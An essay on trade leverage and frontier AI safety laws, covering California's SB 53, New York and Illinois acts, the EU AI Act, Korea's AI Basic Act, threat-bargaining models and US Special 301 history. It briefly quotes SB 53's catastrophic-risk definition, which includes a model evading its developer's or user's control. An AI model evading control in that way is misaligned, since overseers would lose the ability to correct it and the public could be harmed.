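# Trade pressure as a route for exporting or suppressing national AI safety rules

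## Trade leverage, intellectual property rules and AI safety rules

Trade leverage is the power to change another country's policy by offering trade, withholding it or threatening to withhold it. From the 1980s onward the United States, and to a lesser extent the European Union, used it to spread patent and copyright law. They threatened tariffs against countries with weak protection, offered market access to countries that strengthened it, and wrote minimum standards into trade agreements. Many governments rewrote their laws under this pressure. Some also avoided using lawful exceptions, such as letting a local factory make a cheap copy of a patented medicine.

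Governments have begun to pass safety laws for the most capable AI models, and the US government has put the best known of these laws on its list of foreign trade barriers. The trade tools that spread patent and copyright law around the world might also spread AI safety rules, or stop countries from having them. In either case, one state (the sender) applies trade pressure to change the law of another (the target).

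### How trade becomes leverage

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importing firm pays it, but it also hurts foreign producers, who sell less or have to cut their prices. Market access means all the terms on which foreign firms may sell in a country, including tariffs. Other rules that make foreign sales harder, such as quotas, licensing requirements and product standards, are called non-tariff barriers.

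That category has no clear boundary. A compulsory crash test keeps out some foreign cars even if the legislature didn't intend it to, so a government that dislikes a foreign regulation can nearly always describe it as a barrier. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements, publishes a yearly list of such complaints called the National Trade Estimate. USTR can also open investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation with tariffs.

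Poorer countries are also exposed to pressure through trade preferences, the reduced or zero tariffs that many rich countries charge them on a range of goods. Donors grant these preferences voluntarily, without tariff cuts in return, and can attach conditions or withdraw them.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, limits trade pressure to some degree. Its members promise to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings and, with exceptions for preferences and free trade agreements, to treat one another alike. They also accept TRIPS, the WTO agreement that sets minimum standards for intellectual property. If a member breaks the rules and does not then comply, the WTO can authorise the complaining country to raise tariffs against it. The system has been weaker since December 2019, when its appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked new appointments.

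AI models mostly cross borders as online services, which do not pass through customs. A government that threatens tariffs over another country's AI law therefore has to target goods such as cars or steel, and the industry that would suffer is rarely the one the law regulates.

### What patents and copyright do

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, normally for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright lets authors control the copying of books, films, music and software. It lasts much longer than a patent and requires no application. Both rights tend to raise prices while they last. The usual justification is that without these rights, fewer people would pay for the research or the writing.

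Both rights also apply only in the country that grants them. An American patent on a drug, for example, does not prevent a factory in India from making it. Companies that sell technology abroad therefore need foreign legislatures to protect it, and those legislatures have often had good reasons not to. If a country imports most of its technology, stronger protection raises its prices and the royalties it pays to foreigners, while its own market is usually too small to affect how much the world invents. The country also loses the chance to learn by copying. Until 1891, the United States gave foreign authors no copyright, and American publishers freely reprinted British books. From the early 1970s until 2005, India granted patents on processes for making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, and it built a large generic drug industry in those years.

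Stronger intellectual property rules may also benefit the country that adopts them. Foreign firms may keep their newest technology out of a country where rivals can copy it, and a country with inventors of its own has more to gain from protecting them. But many governments judged that they would not yet benefit, so the countries seeking these rules needed leverage.

A stronger patent law in the target country earns money for the sender's companies, while a safety law there costs AI developers money and benefits anyone a dangerous model might harm, including people in other countries. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. Seven are American and one is European. The United States, which has used trade leverage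 most, therefore has a commercial reason to resist foreign safety rules. It would need some other motive, such as fear of an accident abroad, to export them.

### What AI safety rules require

Frontier AI safety rules legally require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, reduce and report severe risks. Whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps.

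California's SB 53 was the first such law in the United States. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

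Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and report on their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute largely lets developers decide what the framework contains, and it sets no risk level at which a release must stop. Much of its force comes from a clause that makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework.

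New York and Illinois adopted most of this text, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, includes both provisions and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

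The EU AI Act is much broader, and only part of it concerns frontier safety. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, summarise its training data and follow EU copyright law. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says the Commission can now demand access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties on "high-risk"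 uses of AI, such as those in hiring or policing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs for safety duties. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, lists further criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks across the model's life cycle and run a system for responding to safety incidents.

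| Law | Coverage | Main safety duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | All such models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Documentation; above the threshold, also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
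| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOPs plus further criteria | Risk assessment and mitigation; incident-response system | 30 million won (about $20,300) | In force since 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs; main duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
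| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York; yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

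The EU's penalties are much larger than South Korea's. A 3% fine on Microsoft's revenue for fiscal year 2025, which Nagrath gives as $281.7 billion, would be about $8.5 billion. In South Korea, a developer that neglects its safety duties risks a fine of about $20,300, and only if it ignores a corrective order. If trade officials chose which law to complain about by the size of the fines alone, they would start with the EU's.

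The thresholds also matter because few models currently meet them. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs today and reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. South Korea's government believed at the start of 2026 that no model anywhere met its criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Korean law therefore seems to have taken effect with nobody subject to its safety duties. Its extra criteria may explain the difference from Crowell & Moring's count.

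### Other digital rules in the same disputes

Trade disputes over "digital regulation" usually involve several kinds of law, most of which have little to do with dangerous models. Digital services taxes raise revenue from large online companies that have no local office to tax. Platform competition laws limit the market power of app stores and search engines. Content rules specify what platforms must remove or display, and procurement rules determine whose AI a government buys. A country could give up all of these and keep its frontier safety law, or give up the safety law and keep the others.

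The 2026 National Trade Estimate is an example of this bundling. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, reviewed it for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the administration's trade policy. St. Louis counted entries on cross-border data flow restrictions in 34 jurisdictions, digital competition laws or proposals in nine and digital services taxes in eight. The AI entries cover the EU AI Act and policies in five other jurisdictions. St. Louis reads those five as largely complaints about support for local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies and the procurement rules of South Korea and Ecuador. On this reading, only one of the six AI entries clearly involves a frontier safety law, so counting all six as attacks on AI safety would badly overstate the pressure.

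Even a complaint about the AI Act may not concern its safety rules. Nagrath objects to the burden on American companies, but does not distinguish the duties on general-purpose models from those on high-risk systems in fields such as health care and policing. Nagrath also quotes a maximum fine of 7% of turnover, which applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. The cap for general-purpose models is 3%. If Washington won a concession on high-risk systems, European and American companies would find it easier to sell medical software, but the duty to assess a frontier model for systemic risk could remain unchanged.

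Nagrath's central point does apply to the safety rules, though. The thresholds apply regardless of a developer's nationality, but the burden falls mostly on Americans because they build most of the models. Trade lawyers have long disagreed about whether an equal rule with an unequal effect counts as a trade barrier.

### Threat, bargain and voluntary adoption

A country may adopt another's rules under threat, as part of a bargain, or voluntarily. These differ in what happens to a government that refuses. A government that defies a threat ends up worse off than before, with new tariffs or a lost trade preference, while one that turns down a bargain stays where it was and forgoes extra market access. In voluntary adoption, nobody has attached a consequence to refusing. A government copies a foreign law because it likes the law or because companies already comply with it. The Brussels effect,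 the spread of EU rules abroad without any threat from the EU, is an example of voluntary adoption.

The American states are a clear example of voluntary adoption. California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York then amended its own act to match it more closely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois started from the same model and made it stricter by requiring audits. These changes show that copying can weaken a rule or strengthen it. But the three states share a country, a language and a set of companies, so their example is weak evidence about what sovereign governments would do.

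South Korea may be a better test. Its threshold of 10²⁶ matches California's and the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The match is consistent with a technical standard outliving the order that introduced it, though it does not prove copying. The EU's influence is harder to find. *Korea's New AI Law*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, points out that the Korean act, unlike the EU's, does not set separate duties for general-purpose AI.

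Threats and bargains are harder to tell apart. A sender can raise tariffs and then offer to lower them in exchange for a change of law, which looks like a bargain on paper. St. Louis sees the Agreements on Reciprocal Trade this way, arguing that countries signed them under threat. In these bilateral deals, which the United States has negotiated since 2025, partners make policy commitments in exchange for tariff terms. A defender of the agreements could reply that the partners received lower tariffs than they would otherwise have paid. Both descriptions can be accurate because they start from different baselines. The first compares the deal with the tariff before the sender acted, and the second compares it with the tariff the sender had announced by the time the talks began.

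## When a trade threat changes another country's law

A government that faces a trade threat has to weigh what its law is worth against what the tariffs might cost. In the simplest version of this choice, the target drops the law if

pL + R > V

V is the value of the law to the target's government, including any votes it would lose by conceding. L is the loss to the target if the sender carries out the threat, and p is the chance that the sender does so if the target refuses. R is any reward for conceding, such as a lower tariff on another product.

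Suppose a country exports $20 billion of goods a year to the sender, and a new tariff would cut those sales by 15%, or $3 billion. Exporters would lose only the profit on those sales, because they would save the cost of making the unsold goods. If the profit is 30%, L is $0.9 billion a year. Suppose also that the law is worth $0.2 billion a year to the government, and the sender offers nothing for dropping it. If officials put p at 0.4, they expect refusal to cost $0.36 billion, so they yield. At 0.2, the expected loss is only $0.18 billion, so they hold out. The tipping point is a p of about 0.22. Near that point, a small reward can also change the decision. At p = 0.2, anything above $20 million a year would persuade them to yield.

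These numbers are invented, and no government can calculate exactly how much its own law is worth. But the inequality separates how much a tariff would hurt from how likely it is to be imposed, and talk of "leverage" tends to mix up the two.

### Why blocking a law is easier than spreading one

If the sender wants the target to adopt a new law, the target has an option besides obeying and refusing. It can pass the law and leave it unenforced, which is paper compliance. Let K be the yearly cost of passing and fully enforcing the law, k the cost of a sham, and q the chance that the sender detects the sham. If the sender treats a sham it has detected like a refusal, the sham has an expected cost of k + qpL. The target therefore enforces the law only if

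K − k < qpL

In this example, the threat is the same as before, with p = 0.4 and L = $0.9 billion, and q is 0.25. Full enforcement costs $200 million a year and sham enforcement $20 million.

| Target's response | Expected yearly cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | pL | $360 million |
| Pass the law and enforce it | K | $200 million |
| Pass the law without enforcing it | k + qpL | $110 million |

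The target chooses the sham, passing the law without enforcing it. The threat was strong enough to make it give up a law worth $200 million, but is too weak to make it enforce one that costs the same amount. To get real enforcement, the sender would have to detect more than half of all shams, or double the expected punishment to more than $720 million. A reward helps only if the sender can take it back after detecting a sham, because otherwise a target that never enforces the law also gets the reward.

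A sender that wants to block a law mostly avoids this problem. The target needs no budget to do nothing, and a safety law cannot bind companies unless the government publishes it, so q is close to 1. The target could still pursue some of the same aims through informal guidance or the terms on which it buys AI, but these are weaker. Enforcement is much harder to see from abroad. A foreign official would need to know whether the regulator had read a developer's risk assessment critically and asked for changes. In South Korea, apparently no model met the criteria when the law took effect, so there was no enforcement to observe.

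The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, drew a similar distinction between deterrence, which stops an opponent from starting something, and "compellence", which makes the opponent act. A deterrent threat needs no deadline, because the target complies by doing nothing, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and some account of how much action is enough. A demand not to pass an AI safety law is complete as it stands, whereas a demand to pass a good one leaves the two governments to argue about thresholds, audits, staff and fines. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) analysed threats of economic sanctions between 1945 and 2005 and found that they succeeded more often when the sender stated exactly what it wanted.

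Schelling also noted that a deterrent threat can be far larger than what it protects, because the sender doesn't have to carry it out if it works. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. Such a tariff would also be very expensive for American importers, but only if a country imposed the tax anyway and Trump carried out the threat. With compellence, the sender often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target complies, so it must choose one it can bear for that long.

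A demand to repeal an existing law is compellence too, since the target has to act, but compliance is about as easy to check as inaction. Canada had enacted a digital services tax, with a collection due on 30 June 2025. It halted the collection and promised a bill to rescind the tax, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), and trade talks with Washington resumed. Nobody needed an inspection to see whether Canada was still collecting the tax. A repeal of the EU AI Act's safety duties would be just as visible. The EU would have to reverse itself in public, though, whereas a country with only a draft bill can let it lapse.

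### What makes a threat costly and credible

The loss L depends first on how much the target sells to the sender. In *The New Containment Doctrine*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Nguyen and Luck found that smaller economies such as Cambodia and Guatemala had accepted US clauses against discriminatory digital taxes and rules in exchange for tariff relief, while Brazil, South Korea and the EU had resisted similar pressure. These disputes concerned taxes and platform rules, but L depends on exports in the same way when the dispute is over AI safety.

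Even a very dependent country may be able to bear a particular tariff. On 22 August 2026 the United States put a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, roughly 5% of what Canada sells to it each year, according to PBS News' *U.S. imposes 50% tariffs on $20 billion worth of Canadian products* (2026). Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *New US tariffs hit $28 billion of Canadian exports*, which uses Canadian dollars, quotes economists who put the affected exports at 0.8% of Canada's GDP and thought the tariff might take 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points off growth in both 2026 and 2027. Canada had suspended trade talks rather than accept the last US proposals.

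Other markets also limit L. In *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a formal model of sanctions, the sender and the target bid for a third country's cooperation. The sender succeeds only if it can credibly offer that country at least as much as the target can. Exporters therefore have less to fear if they have another large buyer, and more to fear if several big markets act together, as they would in a trade club.

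Morgan and Kobayashi argue that firms adapt to sanctions by finding new customers or new business, so the loss may also be closer to a one-time cost than a yearly one. If the exporters in the example recover after one year, the tariff costs them $0.9 billion in total, while a law worth $0.2 billion a year is worth $1 billion over five years, ignoring interest. The target would then keep its law even if it were certain to face the tariff.

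The chance p depends largely on what the tariff would cost the sender. In January 2026, Trump threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland and then withdrew the threat. NDTV's *Trump's Tariffs Do Bite When He Actually Imposes Them* suggests he withdrew it because Europe had prepared a retaliation package and US stocks and government bonds had fallen sharply. But retaliation also costs the target. Canada answered the August tariffs on a "dollar-for-dollar, rate-for-rate" basis, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Oxford Economics' *Trade war flare-up will cost Canada* estimates that the US tariffs and the Canadian response together will lower Canada's GDP by 0.3 percentage points in 2027 and raise its consumer prices by about as much.

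The country making the threat also needs legal authority to carry it out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, and the temporary replacement could last only 150 days. The administration used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 for the August tariffs on Canada. BLG's *Anyone, anyone?* (2026) describes that section as the latest in a long series of legal vehicles. The ruling made some threats harder to carry out, but the administration could still make them.

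Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 of Trump's tariff threats and new trade investigations between November 2024 and January 2026. He had carried out about a quarter and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026). A quarter is probably too low an estimate of p, the chance of a tariff *after a refusal*, because the count includes threats that Trump dropped after declaring a win and others that were still pending. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, which cover many senders, 491 threats failed, and the sender then imposed sanctions in 285 of those cases (58%).

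Bloomberg's analysts also noticed that Trump tended to retreat from the threats that would have raised US tariffs most. If that pattern is general, p falls as L rises, and a bigger threat may add no leverage. In the example, doubling L to $1.8 billion would add none if p fell from 0.2 to 0.1.

In CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction*, William Reinsch wrote in the summer of 2026 that many governments now respond to US trade threats by signing a loosely worded agreement, letting Trump announce a victory, and then delaying or reinterpreting what they promised. He says the US usually answers this paper compliance with another tariff threat. But discounting these threats is risky. When Reinsch wrote, it was unclear whether Trump would impose the 50% tariff he had threatened on Canadian goods, and he later did.

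### Whether conceding brings relief

So far the model assumes that a target which gives in avoids the tariff. If there is a chance *a* that the tariff comes anyway, conceding only removes the difference, and the target yields only if

(p − a)L + R > V

With p at 0.4 and *a* at 0.2, conceding saves the target $0.18 billion in expected losses, which is less than the law is worth. The target therefore holds out, even though it takes the threat as seriously as before. Schelling argued that threats in general work by giving someone a choice, so the promise not to punish a target that complies must also be believable. He thought this promise was harder to make convincing in compellence, because a target that gives way once may face a second demand.

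The problem is worse when the country making the threat is more powerful. In a 2018 survey reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was demanding that the US recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. When the scenario gave China military superiority in the region, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. They trusted the assurances more if China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. Trade ministers may not think like members of the public imagining a military crisis, but they have the same reason to ask what a much larger partner will want next.

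A month after Canada gave up its digital services tax, the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. COPA's *Trump Raises Tariffs on Canadian Goods, but CUSMA Offers Relief* estimates that 80–90% of Canadian exports were exempt. A year later, the United States imposed a 50% tariff on some Canadian goods. The stated grievances were Canadian bans on American alcohol and restrictions on dairy (Ha, 2026, *Trump to impose 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods*). Days after that tariff took effect, Trump announced that tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks, car parts and steel would rise to 50% in January 2027 (Setser, *The Real Cost of the U.S.-Canada Trade Breakdown*). Giving up the tax restarted negotiations but gave Canada no lasting protection from tariffs, though Canada might have faced worse if it had kept the tax.

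A formal trade agreement may not protect a country from such threats either. Trump wrote that the 100% tariff over digital taxes "will supersede Trade Deals made with the Country". A government that had made concessions on other subjects could thus lose the tariff terms it received in return.

Assurances are even weaker when one threat covers several complaints. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, describes how South Africa's leaders resisted pressure over their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s. They expected sanctions to continue even if they gave it up, because other governments were also punishing them for apartheid. A country that faces one tariff threat over its digital tax, platform rules and AI law is in a similar position. Dropping the AI law would help only if the threatening government said clearly which part of the tariff it would then remove.

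### How often threats succeed

The success of trade threats is hard to measure because the recorded cases differ systematically from all the cases that occurred, a problem known as selection bias. A target that expects to lose has good reason to give way early, perhaps after a private warning, and neither government may want to publicise it. This skews the record toward targets that resisted. A well-known study by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott put the success rate of economic sanctions from 1900 to 1990 at 34%, but only five of its 116 cases had ended at the threat stage.

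Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, studied 195 cases in which the United States had threatened other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. He chose these areas because they have formal procedures for making threats, which leave a written record. In 135 of the cases the United States never imposed sanctions, and it won significant concessions in two-thirds of those. It succeeded in only 42% of the cases where it did impose sanctions. Drezner did not count a case as a success if the target changed its law but did not enforce it.

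His environmental cases fit poorly with the claim that laws are hard to spread. The United States wanted other countries to pass and enforce stricter rules, and it succeeded in 35 of the 38 cases that ended with a threat and 20 of the other 38, in which it imposed sanctions. Perhaps violations were easier to detect. It is simpler to check whether a fishing fleet uses a banned net than whether an AI developer has assessed a risk properly. In that case, the environmental record is encouraging for exporting AI safety rules only if outsiders can find something similarly simple to check.

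Drezner found that threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions, but Morgan and Kobayashi's later and much broader data show the reverse. Of their 625 threats, only 21% succeeded before the sender imposed anything, while 33% of imposed sanctions worked. The two studies cover different countries and disputes and define success differently, so neither figure is a good forecast for a threat over an AI law. Nooruddin (2002) corrected statistically for selection and found that the unmeasured factors that lead a sender to impose sanctions also make them less likely to work. Drezner objected that this analysis left out the threat stage, where he expected most of the successes.

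None of these datasets captures cases where a government abandons a plan before anyone threatens it, as when a ministry shelves a draft AI law because it fears Washington's reaction. Omitting these cases understates the effect of trade pressure. The opposite bias also exists, since senders may not bother to threaten governments they expect to refuse.

Morgan and Kobayashi's results are also a reason for caution about bargaining models, including this one. They tested more specific predictions, such as that threats work better when the sender cares more about the issue, and found almost no support for them. The broad expectation that costlier threats succeed more often has been better supported.

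### What the model leaves out

A trade threat creates allies for the sender inside the target country, which the model leaves out because it treats each government as having a single set of interests. A carmaker with no stake in an AI law has a strong reason to lobby against it once the law exposes the carmaker to a tariff, alongside any local AI developer that dislikes the rules. Whether the government gives in then depends on who defends the law. Nguyen and Luck attribute Brazil's refusal to withdraw a bill on digital platforms partly to domestic support for regulating them. A frontier safety law may have fewer organised defenders, because it protects people against accidents that have mostly not happened yet.

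Public anger works in the other direction, because a government that concedes to a bully loses votes, which raises V. Conceding can also damage its reputation. When Canada dropped its digital tax, experts quoted in The Hill Times' *Digital services tax retreat risks showing 'Canada will fold'* warned that it would look weak in the rest of the negotiations. Angry citizens can also punish the sender directly. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. senator issues blunt appeal to trade czar as tourism tanks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, with Canadian tourism to the United States falling, a US senator urged the administration's trade chief to improve relations with Canada.

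Persuasion is also missing. A sender might convince the target that a safety law protects the target's own citizens, for example by sharing test results that show what a model can do. The target would then prefer real enforcement to a sham, and no threat would be necessary. Adding a tariff deadline could make the argument less convincing, because officials would have reason to wonder whether the sender cares about safety or about its own companies.

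## How the United States used tariff threats to spread intellectual property law

Since the 1980s the United States has had a legal procedure for turning a company's complaint about foreign copying into a tariff threat. It has used the procedure against South Korea, Brazil, Thailand, China and many others, and is now using it against Vietnam. Most of these governments eventually passed the laws the United States wanted, but the procedure has been much less successful at getting them to enforce those laws.

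### How copying became a trade issue

Until the early 1980s, an American company that suspected people in another country of copying its products usually told the US embassy there, which handled each case separately. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) traces how this work moved to trade officials, who had more to bargain with.

The Trade Act of 1974 gave the United States legal authority for tariff threats, though Congress did not write it with patents or copyright in mind. Section 301 let the president retaliate to enforce US rights under trade agreements, and it let companies petition for an investigation of a foreign government. Makers of agricultural chemicals were early to seek trade pressure over intellectual property, and in the late 1970s they got the US government to press Hungary over copied products. In 1982 the US Trade Representative held talks with Hungary,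 South Korea, Mexico, Singapore and Taiwan about their patent, trademark and copyright laws, and some of those governments promised stronger protection.

Congress then wrote the link into law. A 1983 act on Caribbean trade let the United States withdraw tariff preferences from countries that pirated American films and books. The Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 extended this condition to the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), the main US programme of trade preferences. It also made weak protection of intellectual property a ground for retaliation under Section 301, even if the foreign government had broken no agreement, and let USTR open cases without a petition.

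The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 created Special 301, the yearly review in which the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists countries whose intellectual property protection it finds inadequate. The act also moved much of the authority to retaliate from the president to USTR and set short deadlines for the worst offenders. Schelling thought that threats meant to make someone act need a deadline, and the act gave US negotiators one.

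### From complaint to tariff

A company can petition USTR for a Section 301 investigation at any time or send evidence to the yearly review. For the 2026 review, 38 non-government groups and 19 foreign governments made submissions, according to USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

USTR put 26 trading partners on its lists. Nineteen, including Brazil, Canada and the EU, are on the Watch List, and six are on the Priority Watch List: Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Venezuela. USTR created these two tiers for its own convenience, and placement on either one does not by itself trigger tariffs. If a country stays on the Priority Watch List for a year, USTR must draw up an action plan with benchmarks, and the president may act if the country falls well short of them.

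The 1988 statute defines only the top tier, "priority foreign country", and in 2026 Vietnam was the only country in it. USTR may use this label only for countries whose practices are the most "onerous or egregious" and have the greatest effect on American products. It may not apply the label to a country that is negotiating in good faith or making significant progress in talks. A government can therefore stay out of the top tier by negotiating, which is usually easier than reforming.

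Once USTR has applied the label, the remaining steps follow a timetable, which the Federal Register's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation and Request for Public Comments* (2026) sets out for Vietnam.

| Step | Rule | Vietnam's case |
|---|---|---|
| Industry evidence | Yearly call for submissions, then a hearing | Call on 11 December 2025; hearing on 18 February 2026 |
| Listing | Within 30 days of the National Trade Estimate | 30 April 2026 |
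| Investigation | Decision on whether to open one within 30 days of listing | Opened 29 May 2026 |
| Consultations | USTR requests talks with the target | Request made with the opening of the case |
| Finding and choice of action | Within six months, or nine if USTR extends | First due at the end of November 2026; now 28 February 2027 |
| Retaliation | Within 30 days of a decision to act | Not yet due |

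USTR has to decide whether the target country's practices are unreasonable or discriminatory, and whether they burden American commerce. The statute explicitly allows USTR to find against a country on both counts even if the country complies fully with TRIPS. USTR proposed a finding against Vietnam in the same notice that opened the investigation, about a month before public comments were due.

If the two sides settle, USTR must monitor whether the target keeps its promises, and it can retaliate if the target does not. If they do not settle, USTR can put tariffs on goods unrelated to the complaint.

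USTR can also find against a country and take no action. Ukraine, in 2013, was the last priority foreign country before Vietnam. USTR found its practices unreasonable, but the Obama administration took no action because of the political situation there, according to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a bulletin from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. USTR has to reach a decision by the deadlines, which makes the threat more credible, but it can still decide against tariffs.

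### Who asks for the threats and supplies the data

Much of the demand came from two groups of companies. Drug and chemical makers wanted foreign countries to pass new laws, above all laws allowing patents on medicines themselves. For film studios, record companies and publishers, the existing copyright law was often adequate, and they wanted the police to enforce it.

Drug makers had good access to the administration through Edmund Pratt, the chief executive of Pfizer, who chaired the president's advisory committee on trade negotiations. He and John Opel, the chief executive of IBM, lobbied it together. For copyright holders, the film industry's Jack Valenti and the publishers' Nicholas Veliotes created the International Intellectual Property Alliance in 1984 to use Section 301. The alliance represented more than 1,500 companies, and part of its job was to tell USTR how much piracy there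 was and what it cost. Sell reports that the film industry also lobbied for USTR to have a bigger staff.

USTR had few staff of its own to measure piracy abroad, so it came to rely heavily on the affected industries' estimates of their losses. Sell warns that these may be exaggerated, since the companies that compile them also want the government to act on them. For example, an estimate that treats each illegal copy as a lost sale will be too high, because many people who buy a pirated film for a dollar would not have paid fifteen for a legal one.

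*Aid, Lending, and TRIPS*, a draft paper by Park, tests whether lobbying affects what USTR writes. Park used a language model to score how critical the intellectual property sections of the National Trade Estimate were of each country from 1995 to 2022. More lobbying by American companies predicted harsher assessments, mainly for countries with low incomes per person. Lobbying might increase because piracy has got worse, which would justify harsher assessments. To address this, Park uses an instrumental variable, a statistical method meant to isolate changes in lobbying that have some other cause. The method works only if the instrument affects USTR's assessments through lobbying alone.

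Other groups can testify too. KEI (2026), an American non-profit, told the 2026 review that USTR has for years assumed that strict rules abroad, with few exceptions, serve the national interest, and that this assumption is out of date. But companies file detailed complaints about particular laws and court cases every year, and few non-profits can do the same.

This arrangement is biased, but it makes compliance that exists only on paper easier to detect. A studio's local agent can buy a pirated disc, photograph the shop and send both to Washington, at no cost to the US government. In the model of the previous section, that raises q, the chance that the sender notices sham compliance. AI safety rules have no obvious equivalent. The people who know most about whether a developer assessed a risk properly work for the developer, and they have little reason to report that a foreign regulator is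 too lenient.

### South Korea, Brazil, Thailand and India

South Korea, which sold about 40% of its exports to the United States, gave in to the threat of tariffs without any being imposed. The US Trade Representative opened a case against it in November 1985, on its own initiative. South Korea then gave foreign authors little protection, and it granted patents on processes for making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. The two governments settled in July 1986, and a year later South Korea had new copyright and patent laws in force.

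This was one of the first cases that USTR opened without a petition, under a tougher policy that began in September 1985. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Combating Unfair Foreign Trade Practices* (1987) that Section 301 cases had generally taken a long time. It credited the new policy with several successes in fiscal year 1986 and described even the opening of a case as a credible threat.

Brazil held out for longer. American drug makers petitioned against it in June 1987 because it granted no patents on medicines. In October 1988 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on Brazilian paper products, consumer electronics and some drugs. Brazil sold about $39 million of these goods a year to the United States, well under 1% of its total sales there. If the tariffs had ended all these sales, and exporters had been making a 30% profit on them, Brazil would have lost about $12 million a year, a small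 sum for a country of about 140 million people deciding what to pay for medicine.

In June 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, promised a patent bill, and the United States lifted the tariffs within days. Brazil's congress did not pass the bill until 1996. Because USTR had lifted the tariffs in return for a promise, it had to start again when the bill stalled, and it named Brazil a priority foreign country in 1993. By 1996 Brazil had also joined the WTO and accepted TRIPS, which would have required drug patents by 2005 at the latest. Collor was opening the economy to imports and foreign investment anyway. The tariffs probably helped to put patents on the agenda, but they are hard to credit for a law that passed almost six years after they ended.

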